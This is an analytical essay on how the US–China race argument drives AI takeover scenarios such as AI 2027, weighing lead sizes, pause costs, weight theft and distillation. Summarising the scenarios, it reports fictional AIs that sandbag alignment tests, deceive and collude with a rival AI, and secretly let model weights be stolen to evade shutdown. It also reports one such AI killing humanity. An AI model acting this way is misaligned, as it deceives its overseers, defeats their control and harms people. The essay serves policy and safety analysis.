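# The US–China Race as the Cause of Catastrophe in AI Takeover Scenarios

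## What the race does in an AI takeover story

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story in which AI systems end up holding decisive power over humanity. Forecasters and AI safety researchers write these stories partly to test whether a general worry about advanced AI still makes sense when they have to specify who does what, and in which month. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent example. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who belongs to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the story in April 2025. In the story, the United States and China compete to build the most capable AI, the American AI turns against its makers, and the competition is the main reason they fail to switch it off in time.

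A takeover story has to explain why people don't stop the AI, since they test it in a laboratory and for a good while can shut it down. The AI might hide its intentions perfectly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a scheming AI at this level. But if nobody notices anything, the people in the story have nothing to decide. If somebody does notice, the story has to explain why the work goes on. In many recent scenarios, it goes on because stopping would hand victory to China. This is the race argument, which holds that a developer must continue despite signs of misalignment because a rival would otherwise win.

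Misalignment means that an AI system has goals other than those its developers intended. This can happen because developers train a large neural network on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals in directly. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights are also hard to interpret, so a company can publish principles for its model, train it to follow them, and still have no direct way to check whether the training worked.

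Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a program carries out, and put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. The word can also mean a stock of chips, as when they put China's share of the world's AI-relevant compute at about 12% in mid-2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the story's faster version, the leading company announces AGI in July 2027 and has superintelligence by December, only five months later, because AI systems are by then doing nearly all of the research.

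### From the theft to the two endings

The race in *AI 2027* is between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States, which leads, and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain aims its models at AI research itself, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best internal model. The White House retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain continues its research, and by September it has Agent-4. One copy is a better AI researcher than any human, and hundreds of thousands of copies together give the company a progress multiplier of about 50, meaning that its algorithmic research goes about 50 times faster than humans alone could manage.

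Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. OpenBrain's monitoring detects signs of the misalignment. When the older Agent-3, which tests its successor, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, almost as if the unaltered model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of the network's internal activity also suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover while working on other things.

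The safety researchers write a memo asking OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, measured on internal models, has shrunk to two months. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The government takes a larger role in running the company, and a joint committee of executives and officials must decide whether to shelve Agent-4.

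The story now splits into two endings, and in the race ending the committee makes some quick fixes and keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains autonomy by promising a decisive victory over China. Later it persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. The two AIs then use a sham peace deal to hide their own settlement, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

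In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers catch it in contradictory lies, shut it down and build a replacement that reasons in readable English. To make up for lost time, the government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' compute. The resulting superintelligence is aligned but answers to a small committee, and a settlement with China follows.

### The argument in four premises

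The race argument has four premises. The less worried researchers give most of the argument in a few sentences, when they answer the case their worried colleagues make to the committee, and the rest appears in earlier chapters.

1. **A rival is close behind.** The theft of Agent-2 and a steady trickle of stolen research secrets have kept DeepCent within two months of OpenBrain.
2. **Losing to it would be catastrophic.** The White House already believes that a small gap in AI could undo nuclear deterrence, and company leaders fear that a pause would give China "control over the future".
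3. **The evidence of misalignment is inconclusive.** The probes are known for false alarms, and each oddity in Agent-4's behavior could have an innocent explanation.
4. **No enforceable agreement is available.** The committee hears that a last-minute treaty is unlikely.

Therefore the developer should continue.

If any one of these premises were false, the case for continuing would be much weaker. If DeepCent were two years behind, OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for six months and lose little. It could also wait if coming second meant only a smaller share of the market. Proof that Agent-4 was scheming would settle the matter in favor of stopping, because a country overthrown by its own AI has not won the race. And if each side could verify that the other had stopped, both could stop. The story's characters consider one other way out, which is to sabotage the Chinese project and so lengthen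 OpenBrain's lead, removing the first premise. They set it aside because it would probably require physical strikes on Chinese territory.

The four premises do not by themselves justify continuing, because inconclusive evidence can still point to a high probability of danger. The decision also depends on who bears the burden of proof. OpenBrain had settled that in April 2027, months before the memo, when the general attitude in the company was that its methods seemed to work and that doubters had to justify their doubts. If OpenBrain had instead been required to show that Agent-4 was safe, as regulators require of the maker of a new drug, the same noise tests and probe readings would have been enough to take Agent-4 out of service.

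The second premise, that the Chinese government will be in charge if China wins, is also weaker inside the story than the committee realizes. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too in both endings, so a Chinese victory would most likely have left that AI in control. A pause by OpenBrain alone would therefore not have removed the danger of a takeover, because DeepCent might have caused one. But the outcome the committee most wants to avoid, control by Beijing, was probably never going to happen.

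American officials have helped make the fourth premise true. In August 2027, two months before the committee meets, China is interested in an arms control treaty and approaches American diplomats, who do not take up the offer. Washington prefers to try to lengthen its lead.

### Where the pattern came from

The components of this argument are older than the story. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. That possibility gives the second premise its force. The book also has a passage about unheeded warnings, but rivalry plays little part in it. There, the people who raise the alarm face a long record of false alarms, a clear trend of smarter AI being safer, and large industries with money at stake.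 National competition appears only as one reason those industries matter to governments.

At about the same time, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented a small mathematical model of a race in a 2013 paper called *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams, with no nationality specified, compete to finish first, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can raise the chance of disaster.

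Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, cast China as the rival and argued that the free world must reach superintelligence first. Kokotajlo and colleagues knew those essays. An appendix to their story describes its slowdown ending as a best guess at how humanity could "muddle through", and links that phrase to Aschenbrenner's own plan for muddling through. Their story uses the same elements differently. One committee has to consider both the warning and the rival in the same month, and in one of the two endings fear of the rival prevails and everyone dies.

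### Three claims about the race

Readers can easily take a story like this as evidence for three claims: that a race is happening, that a race would cause a takeover, and that America needs to win. A person can accept one of these and reject the others.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that a narrative of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, though they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". As one example of the narrative, they cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation to Congress for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

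The claim that a race would cause a takeover is conditional, so it could be true even if no race has begun. Rendall and colleagues think a race could push safety practices to the bottom and end in a loss of control over AI. In *AI 2027* this pressure acts well before the committee meets, since Agent-4 comes out misaligned partly because decision-makers will not give up performance for safety. But in the slowdown ending, racing does not lead to a takeover. In April 2028 OpenBrain is about to let its newest AI design still more capable successors. AI systems wrote most of the safety tests, and some people beg for more time. The company again puts the race first and refuses, because DeepCent is close behind. Humanity survives because the earlier work on alignment happens to have succeeded. So in *AI 2027*, putting the race first leads to a takeover only if the AI is also misaligned.

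People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether one side should race, because the answer depends on values and odds. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win. Rendall and colleagues want the country to put AI safety first, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. They add that a race has at most one winner, which might not be the United States.

Kokotajlo and colleagues make the first two claims in a qualified form and reject the third. They offer the story as a tentative forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation". A note from November 2025 explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. They call slowing down a better choice than racing, but they endorse neither branch as a plan. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong exchange, they deny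 wanting to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also argues that a verified deal is the least bad plan available, because racing to superintelligence creates five huge problems, including a third world war and AIs that nobody can control.

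Readers can still draw different conclusions from the first story. Vice President JD Vance has read it, according to Axios, and a reader in his position could conclude that the race has to stop, or that a two-month lead was too small.

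## How large a lead is and what a pause would cost

The argument for keeping Agent-4 in use relies on OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent, which means that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was two months ago. How long OpenBrain could pause without losing its lead depends on how fast DeepCent would make the same progress. DeepCent has less compute and weaker AI to help with its research, so it could take longer than two months to catch up.

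### The lead in the story

*AI 2027* puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind on internal models, mainly because of the stolen Agent-2. OpenBrain's progress multiplier that month is 25 and DeepCent's is 10.

Compute explains most of the difference in speed. American companies have 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. China has put almost all of its share behind DeepCent, while OpenBrain's competitors hold most of America's. So although America has seven times as much compute as China, OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent. The White House has a contingency plan to raise OpenBrain's share to 50% by taking data centers from the trailing American companies.

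OpenBrain's multiplier, which is 1.5 in early 2026, accounts for the time spent waiting for experiments to run. But it covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its ordinary pace. A multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

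A month of lead also represents more research as multipliers rise. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 equals about nine months of human research. OpenBrain's multiplier goes from 10 to 25 between June and August 2027, and if it rises steadily, those two months equal about 35 months of human research. So although DeepCent has gone from six months behind to two, it has roughly four times as much research to do to catch up.

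### From a lead to a pause

Suppose OpenBrain stops all work on more capable AI in August 2027 and DeepCent carries on. The simplest estimate holds both multipliers constant. In two months at 25, OpenBrain did 50 months' worth of human research. DeepCent does 10 months' worth each month, so it needs five months to catch up. In general:

pause until the rival draws level = lead × (leader's multiplier ÷ rival's multiplier)

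This estimate holds only if OpenBrain worked at a multiplier of 25 for the whole two months and DeepCent stays at 10. Both companies must also need the same amount of research to reach the same result, DeepCent must get no further help from spies, and OpenBrain must keep what it has while it waits. The formula leaves out growth in compute, but if compute and algorithms each contribute half of progress, and compute grows at its normal speed for both companies, the answer is still a little under five months.

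The assumption of constant rates matters more. Because OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June, DeepCent has about 35 months of human research to catch up on, which would take three and a half months at a multiplier of 10. But DeepCent's multiplier should rise too as its models improve. In October the less worried researchers tell the committee that DeepCent is "still just two months behind". For the lag to stay at two months, DeepCent must be moving as fast as OpenBrain was two months earlier, so its multiplier must be about 25 by October. If it keeps following OpenBrain's path two months behind, it catches up after a two-month pause.

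The story's numbers allow a pause of between two and five months. The low end requires DeepCent to repeat OpenBrain's acceleration with half the compute. There is reason to doubt that it could, because new American restrictions on chip exports in the August chapter make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

Two other things could use up the lead faster. Another theft of model weights could end it in a day. The leader might also have to switch to a less capable AI, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 could multiply the speed of research by 70, but its more transparent replacement, Safer-1, multiplies it by only 20, which is less than OpenBrain's multiplier in August. The switch alone sets OpenBrain back about two months, which was its whole lead, and by December 2027 the two companies have AIs of similar capability.

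However, OpenBrain's compute advantage lets it regain in about two months the lead it lost by backtracking. By December it has its American competitors' compute, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. In February 2028 its multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. This is some evidence against the committee's fear that a pause would give China control of the future, though the recovery depends on what DeepCent does while the two are level. In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence that same December, so a few weeks of equality are much more dangerous at that point than they would have been a year earlier.

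Diminishing returns also affect how much a leader would lose by pausing. By September 2027 OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week and is approaching the limits of Agent-4's design. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example that if human researchers would have reached hard limits in five to ten years, AIs making progress 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival progressing 10 times as fast as humans would take six months to a year. Near such a limit the leader gains little by continuing, and its lead shrinks whether it pauses or not, unless it finds a new approach that moves the limit.

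### The measured gap in late 2026

Outsiders cannot observe how much AI speeds up research inside American or Chinese companies, but they can give models the same tests and look up when an earlier model first reached the same score. Most of these comparisons concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, because several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are not.

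*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

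That number depends heavily on when it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. A new Chinese release could shorten it immediately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

The gap is also not strictly between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so among open-weight models China was ahead by about three months. A Chinese company's unpublished model would not appear in the comparison.

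Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. For open models it was doubling every 3.9 months, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

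The lag in cybersecurity looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A few months before that analysis, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch's later, larger estimate does not show that the gap has widened again.

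The choice of models to compare can also change the estimated lead by several months. In the comments on a LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, one reader calculates that DeepSeek V4-Pro would be either five months or eight to nine months behind, depending on which closed models it is paired with. Another commenter agrees and adds that some of the score thresholds used for the pairing may be judgment calls.

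Dan Wang compares the laboratories directly in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) and puts the American lead at six to nine months. Together, these estimates for 2026 range from about three to nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a gap of six months for mid-2026, which is near the center of that range, although they meant the gap between the best company in each country.

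### Compute and unreleased models

China is much further behind in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are very close to the 70% and 10% in the scenario, which is set in August 2027, although Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up and the scenario counts them by which country's companies have them.

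The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the same data. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI was able to work mainly from customs records because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Customs records on their own would miss smuggled chips, so China may have somewhat more than these figures show.

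A sevenfold difference in compute can also be expressed as a lead in time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI compute doubles every nine months. If total stocks have grown at about the same rate, China has roughly the compute that the United States had two years ago. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Followers can use published methods and learn from released models what is possible, so matching a known level of capability may take much less compute than going beyond it.

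How long a leader could pause depends on which of these gaps is the better guide. Test scores suggest that the rival is a few months behind. The compute figures suggest that it might take much longer to cover the same distance on its own, especially once AI systems do most of the research and the supply of chips for experiments limits progress, as it does at OpenBrain. If the leader's multiplier were twice its rival's, a four-month lead would allow an eight-month pause, but nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio.

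Comparing released models may also misstate the lead, because developers train and test a model before releasing it and can keep it for their own use as long as they like. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. The true American lead is longer than the public one if American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, and shorter if they hold back less.

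In an extreme example from the scenario, OpenBrain still has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3 in May 2027, and DeepCent already has the stolen Agent-2. If DeepCent had released it, every public ranking would have shown China in front, even though OpenBrain's unreleased models were months ahead.

All of this also assumes that both sides have the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress. If so, a lag on American-style tests is weaker evidence of who is winning.

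### Spending a lead on safety

The worried researchers asked only for time to find out what was wrong with Agent-4, though a long pause would have been risky with such a short lead. In August, DeepCent was 50 months' worth of research behind OpenBrain. At constant rates, it would have done 10 months' worth during a one-month pause, leaving four-fifths of the lead. Under the pessimistic assumption that DeepCent was repeating OpenBrain's path at full speed, the pause would have cut the lead from two calendar months to one.

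In the slowdown ending, the investigation takes about a month. The committee votes in October, and by the end of the month the researchers have caught the isolated copies of Agent-4 in contradictory lies. Most of the delay comes afterward, from replacing Agent-4 with a weaker system. The committee could have decided separately whether to investigate Agent-4 and whether to replace it. If the investigation had cleared Agent-4, OpenBrain could have resumed work with most of its lead, and if it had not, the argument for continuing would have collapsed.

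How much a pause would lose also depends on what one compares it with. At the August rates, DeepCent would be 40 months of human research behind after a month's pause, and 65 months behind after another month of racing. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China can accept a 40-month lead, but someone who wants an overwhelming advantage would count the pause as a loss of 25 months. They would count the same loss from a month's pause however large the lead was.

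A large lead can improve safety if the leader is willing to stop and use the extra months to test and repair its systems while the rival is still far behind. This gives people worried about misalignment a reason to support export controls and better security. But in April 2028 OpenBrain still refuses to stop, even with five times DeepCent's compute and a growing advantage in research speed. By then the President has chosen a strategy of outright victory, so the lead is already committed to that goal.

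A growing lead can also frighten the other side. In December 2027, when the two companies' AIs are about equal but OpenBrain has far more compute, Chinese leaders fear that the United States will soon be impossible to catch. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they can't get a slowdown. If the United States planned to build a large lead and use it up later, it would first have to get through that period.

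Sometimes nobody can measure the lead. Officials who know only that a rival is between three and nine months behind will tend to plan for three, since they expect more blame for losing a race than for running one unnecessarily. The committee in the story accepts the two-month figure even though more than half of DeepCent's compute is in a sealed zone with no outside connections. American officials misjudged a hidden rival in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist.

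Measuring the lead more accurately would not necessarily help. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut back on safety, so accurate figures would reassure the leader only if its rival was far behind.

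## Stolen model weights

In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2's weights keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and weaker AI, so without the theft it should fall further behind every month. By the time OpenBrain's AI was capable enough to be dangerous, OpenBrain would probably have a large enough lead to stop and investigate.

By the story's own numbers, OpenBrain's lead in August 2027 would have been much longer without the theft. If DeepCent had never obtained Agent-2 and had stayed six months behind, its progress multiplier that month would have been about 3, as OpenBrain's was in February. OpenBrain's multiplier rose to 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. If it rose steadily between those dates, OpenBrain did about 60 months' worth of human research from February to August. DeepCent would need 20 months to do the same at a constant multiplier of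 3, or six months if it accelerated exactly as OpenBrain had. With the theft, the corresponding figures are three and a half months and two months. The investigation of Agent-4 takes about one month, so without the theft the committee could have paused for it with little to fear from China.

### Two thefts and their consequences

Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal the weights, because OpenBrain would notice a theft and tighten its security. Chinese leaders therefore have to decide in 2026 whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model, and they choose to wait. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking abilities. The President decides against taking over the company and adds security requirements to its defense contract, but China steals the model before the requirements can help.

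The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The retaliatory cyberattacks do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute into its sealed zone. Tension also rises around Taiwan. Besides closing the gap, the theft gives Washington a reason to see DeepCent as an arm of a hostile state and brings the government into OpenBrain eight months before the decision about Agent-4.

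A later scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), repeats this theft and adds a second. DeepCent turns the stolen Agent-2 into its own model, Deep-1. By September 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-4 is working against its makers and expects them to find out. Escaping alone would leave it with little compute, no alibi and no powerful allies. Chinese theft attempts are common, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next attempt succeed without anyone at OpenBrain noticing. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, agrees to cooperate with Agent-4 and learns from it. In late October the White House orders Agent-4 shut down, and by early November the United States is behind China for the first time.

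Agent-4 gave the lead away while OpenBrain was still using Agent-4. Washington's prompt loss of its lead after stopping the suspect AI therefore supports the people who would have kept it running less than it seems to. If an AI helps to guard the weights, any reason to doubt its loyalty is also a reason to doubt how long the lead will last. In this scenario, the close rival and the inconclusive warning are connected, although they are separate premises in the race argument.

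### How hard a theft would be

The usual scale for this question comes from the research organization RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** most professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- **SL4:** most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can each carry out more than 100 a year.
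- **SL5:** most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. It interviewed about 30 experts, who largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the top level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

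OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, when China is planning its theft. Judging by these security levels, a determined state would probably succeed.

Little is publicly known about which RAND security levels AI companies meet. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says this is "of course not publicly stated anywhere" and gives a personal estimate. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale from weights to research secrets. They write that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels. They expect that an ordinary company could also reach level 3, but that levels 4 and 5 might require government support.

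The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 proposed controls, aims to protect against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan for them years ahead. Those dates suggest that SL5 was still years away in 2026. The theft in the story remains plausible, although nobody outside the companies can estimate its probability well.

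### Weights, secrets, distillation and open models

Accusations that China is stealing American AI can refer to copying a model's weights, stealing the research secrets behind it, or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They can also refer to downloading a model that its developer released openly, which isn't theft. Of these, only copying the weights gives a rival a finished model that the developer has kept private.

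RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Those models leaked onto the internet, so the cases show that companies can lose control of their weights, but they are weak evidence of a state's ability to steal weights for itself.

Research secrets are easier to carry away than weights, because a valuable idea can be passed on in a conversation, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that attackers at every level of skill could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely. The possible gains are large, since better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and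 2023. A stolen method can also improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use the method. In *AI 2027*, Russia routinely steals algorithmic secrets but gets little from them because it has no major AI project.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a real example of trade secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports trial evidence that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly in contact with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage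 and theft of trade secrets.

In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) attributes the reversal to insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The State Department sanctioned five linked Chinese entities in October, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The case shows that one insider could take a great deal of material for about a year, but it is weak evidence for a campaign directed from Beijing like the one in the story.

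The evidence for distillation is much more extensive. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) since at least late 2024. They wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". They said that Moonshot, for example, had used large amounts of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

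Distillation itself is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for training competing models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Chinese government documents encouraged distillation in general but contained no instructions for companies to distill American models. An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

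Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, and published figures do not settle the matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate disclosures about seven Chinese laboratories measure distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry.

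If the American agencies are right, the race argument is weaker in one respect. A company that depends on copying a stronger model will struggle to pass it, and if the leader stopped making stronger models, the copier would eventually run out of new material. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But if distillation is only a small part of China's progress, Chinese companies could keep advancing through an American pause.

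Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, so DeepCent cannot buy access and train on Agent-2's answers. The story therefore depends on a theft of weights, even though distillation is by far the better documented practice.

RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. This complicates the theft scenarios less than one might expect, because the strongest open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese, so American companies had more to gain from downloading their rivals' models than Chinese companies did.

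### What a stolen model is worth without the chips

Using a stolen model takes far less compute than training one. The thief needs enough chips to run the model and needs to know its basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Even a country short of chips could easily afford to run one for spying or hacking.

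Speeding up AI research with stolen weights takes a lot of computing power. In March 2027 OpenBrain fills three huge data centers with copies of Agent-2 that produce training data, and uses two more to keep updating the model. DeepCent can run fewer copies and fewer experiments, and it first has to get Agent-2 working efficiently on its own hardware. *AI 2027* nevertheless says that if China stole Agent-1 in early 2026, it could do research nearly 50% faster, almost the same benefit OpenBrain gets. That estimate may be reasonable while AI mostly saves programmers' time, but it looks high once the supply of chips for experiments limits research.

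DeepSeek's example suggests that good methods let a company do much more with a limited supply of chips, though it still needs a lot of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as competitive with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the compute, partly thanks to better algorithms and distillation. The company's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run of V3, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

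A stolen model also goes out of date. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and has Agent-3 a month after the theft. DeepCent catches up completely on the day it gets the weights and is still only two months behind in August, six months after the theft. At that rate the six-month gap would take a year and a half to return, but in the race ending OpenBrain has superintelligence ten months after the theft. The benefit lasts because DeepCent uses Agent-2 to build better models. If AI did little to speed up research, a stolen model would mainly be a free product, and the leader's next release could make it obsolete within months.

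### Better security or no race

People who accept that China could steal the leading model draw opposite conclusions. Some conclude that America should secure its laboratories to stay ahead, as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top of RAND's security scale. Others conclude that no lead will last. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, which would leave the winner of a dangerous race with little benefit.

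Securing the laboratories to SL5 will come too late if it takes until 2028 or 2029 and the race is decided in 2027. At the higher security levels, companies might have to isolate research groups, vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to reshape how organizations work. The measures would also slow research, and racing companies care most about speed, so a company with a two-month lead will be reluctant to adopt them, even to protect that lead.

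The opposite conclusion supports a joint halt better than it supports stopping alone. If China already has a copy of the leading model, it can keep improving that copy while America waits. A country that wants to pause alone therefore has a strong reason to protect its weights first, since in the story the theft cuts the shortest safe pause from six months to two. But better protection would not have prevented the second theft in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* unless OpenBrain had also taken Agent-4 off its own security work.

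## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, the stolen weights matter so much because the Chinese government wants superintelligence and has put almost all of the country's compute behind DeepCent. A company with the same weights but without that backing might use them to sell customer service software. American officials can measure a lead of three to nine months and still not know what the trailing companies or the Chinese government are trying to build.

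Many people who make the race argument admit they know little about whether China is racing to superintelligence. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes people in the AI industry who said they were not China experts and then defended American strategy by citing what China would do.

### Four tests

A government can want AI in every factory without wanting to be first to superintelligence. If it were racing, it would probably name superintelligence as a national goal, or at least AGI as a step toward it. It would probably also bring the best researchers and chips together in a central project, and spend enough to match the goal. It would probably act as if being first mattered, and accept some sacrifices to save time.

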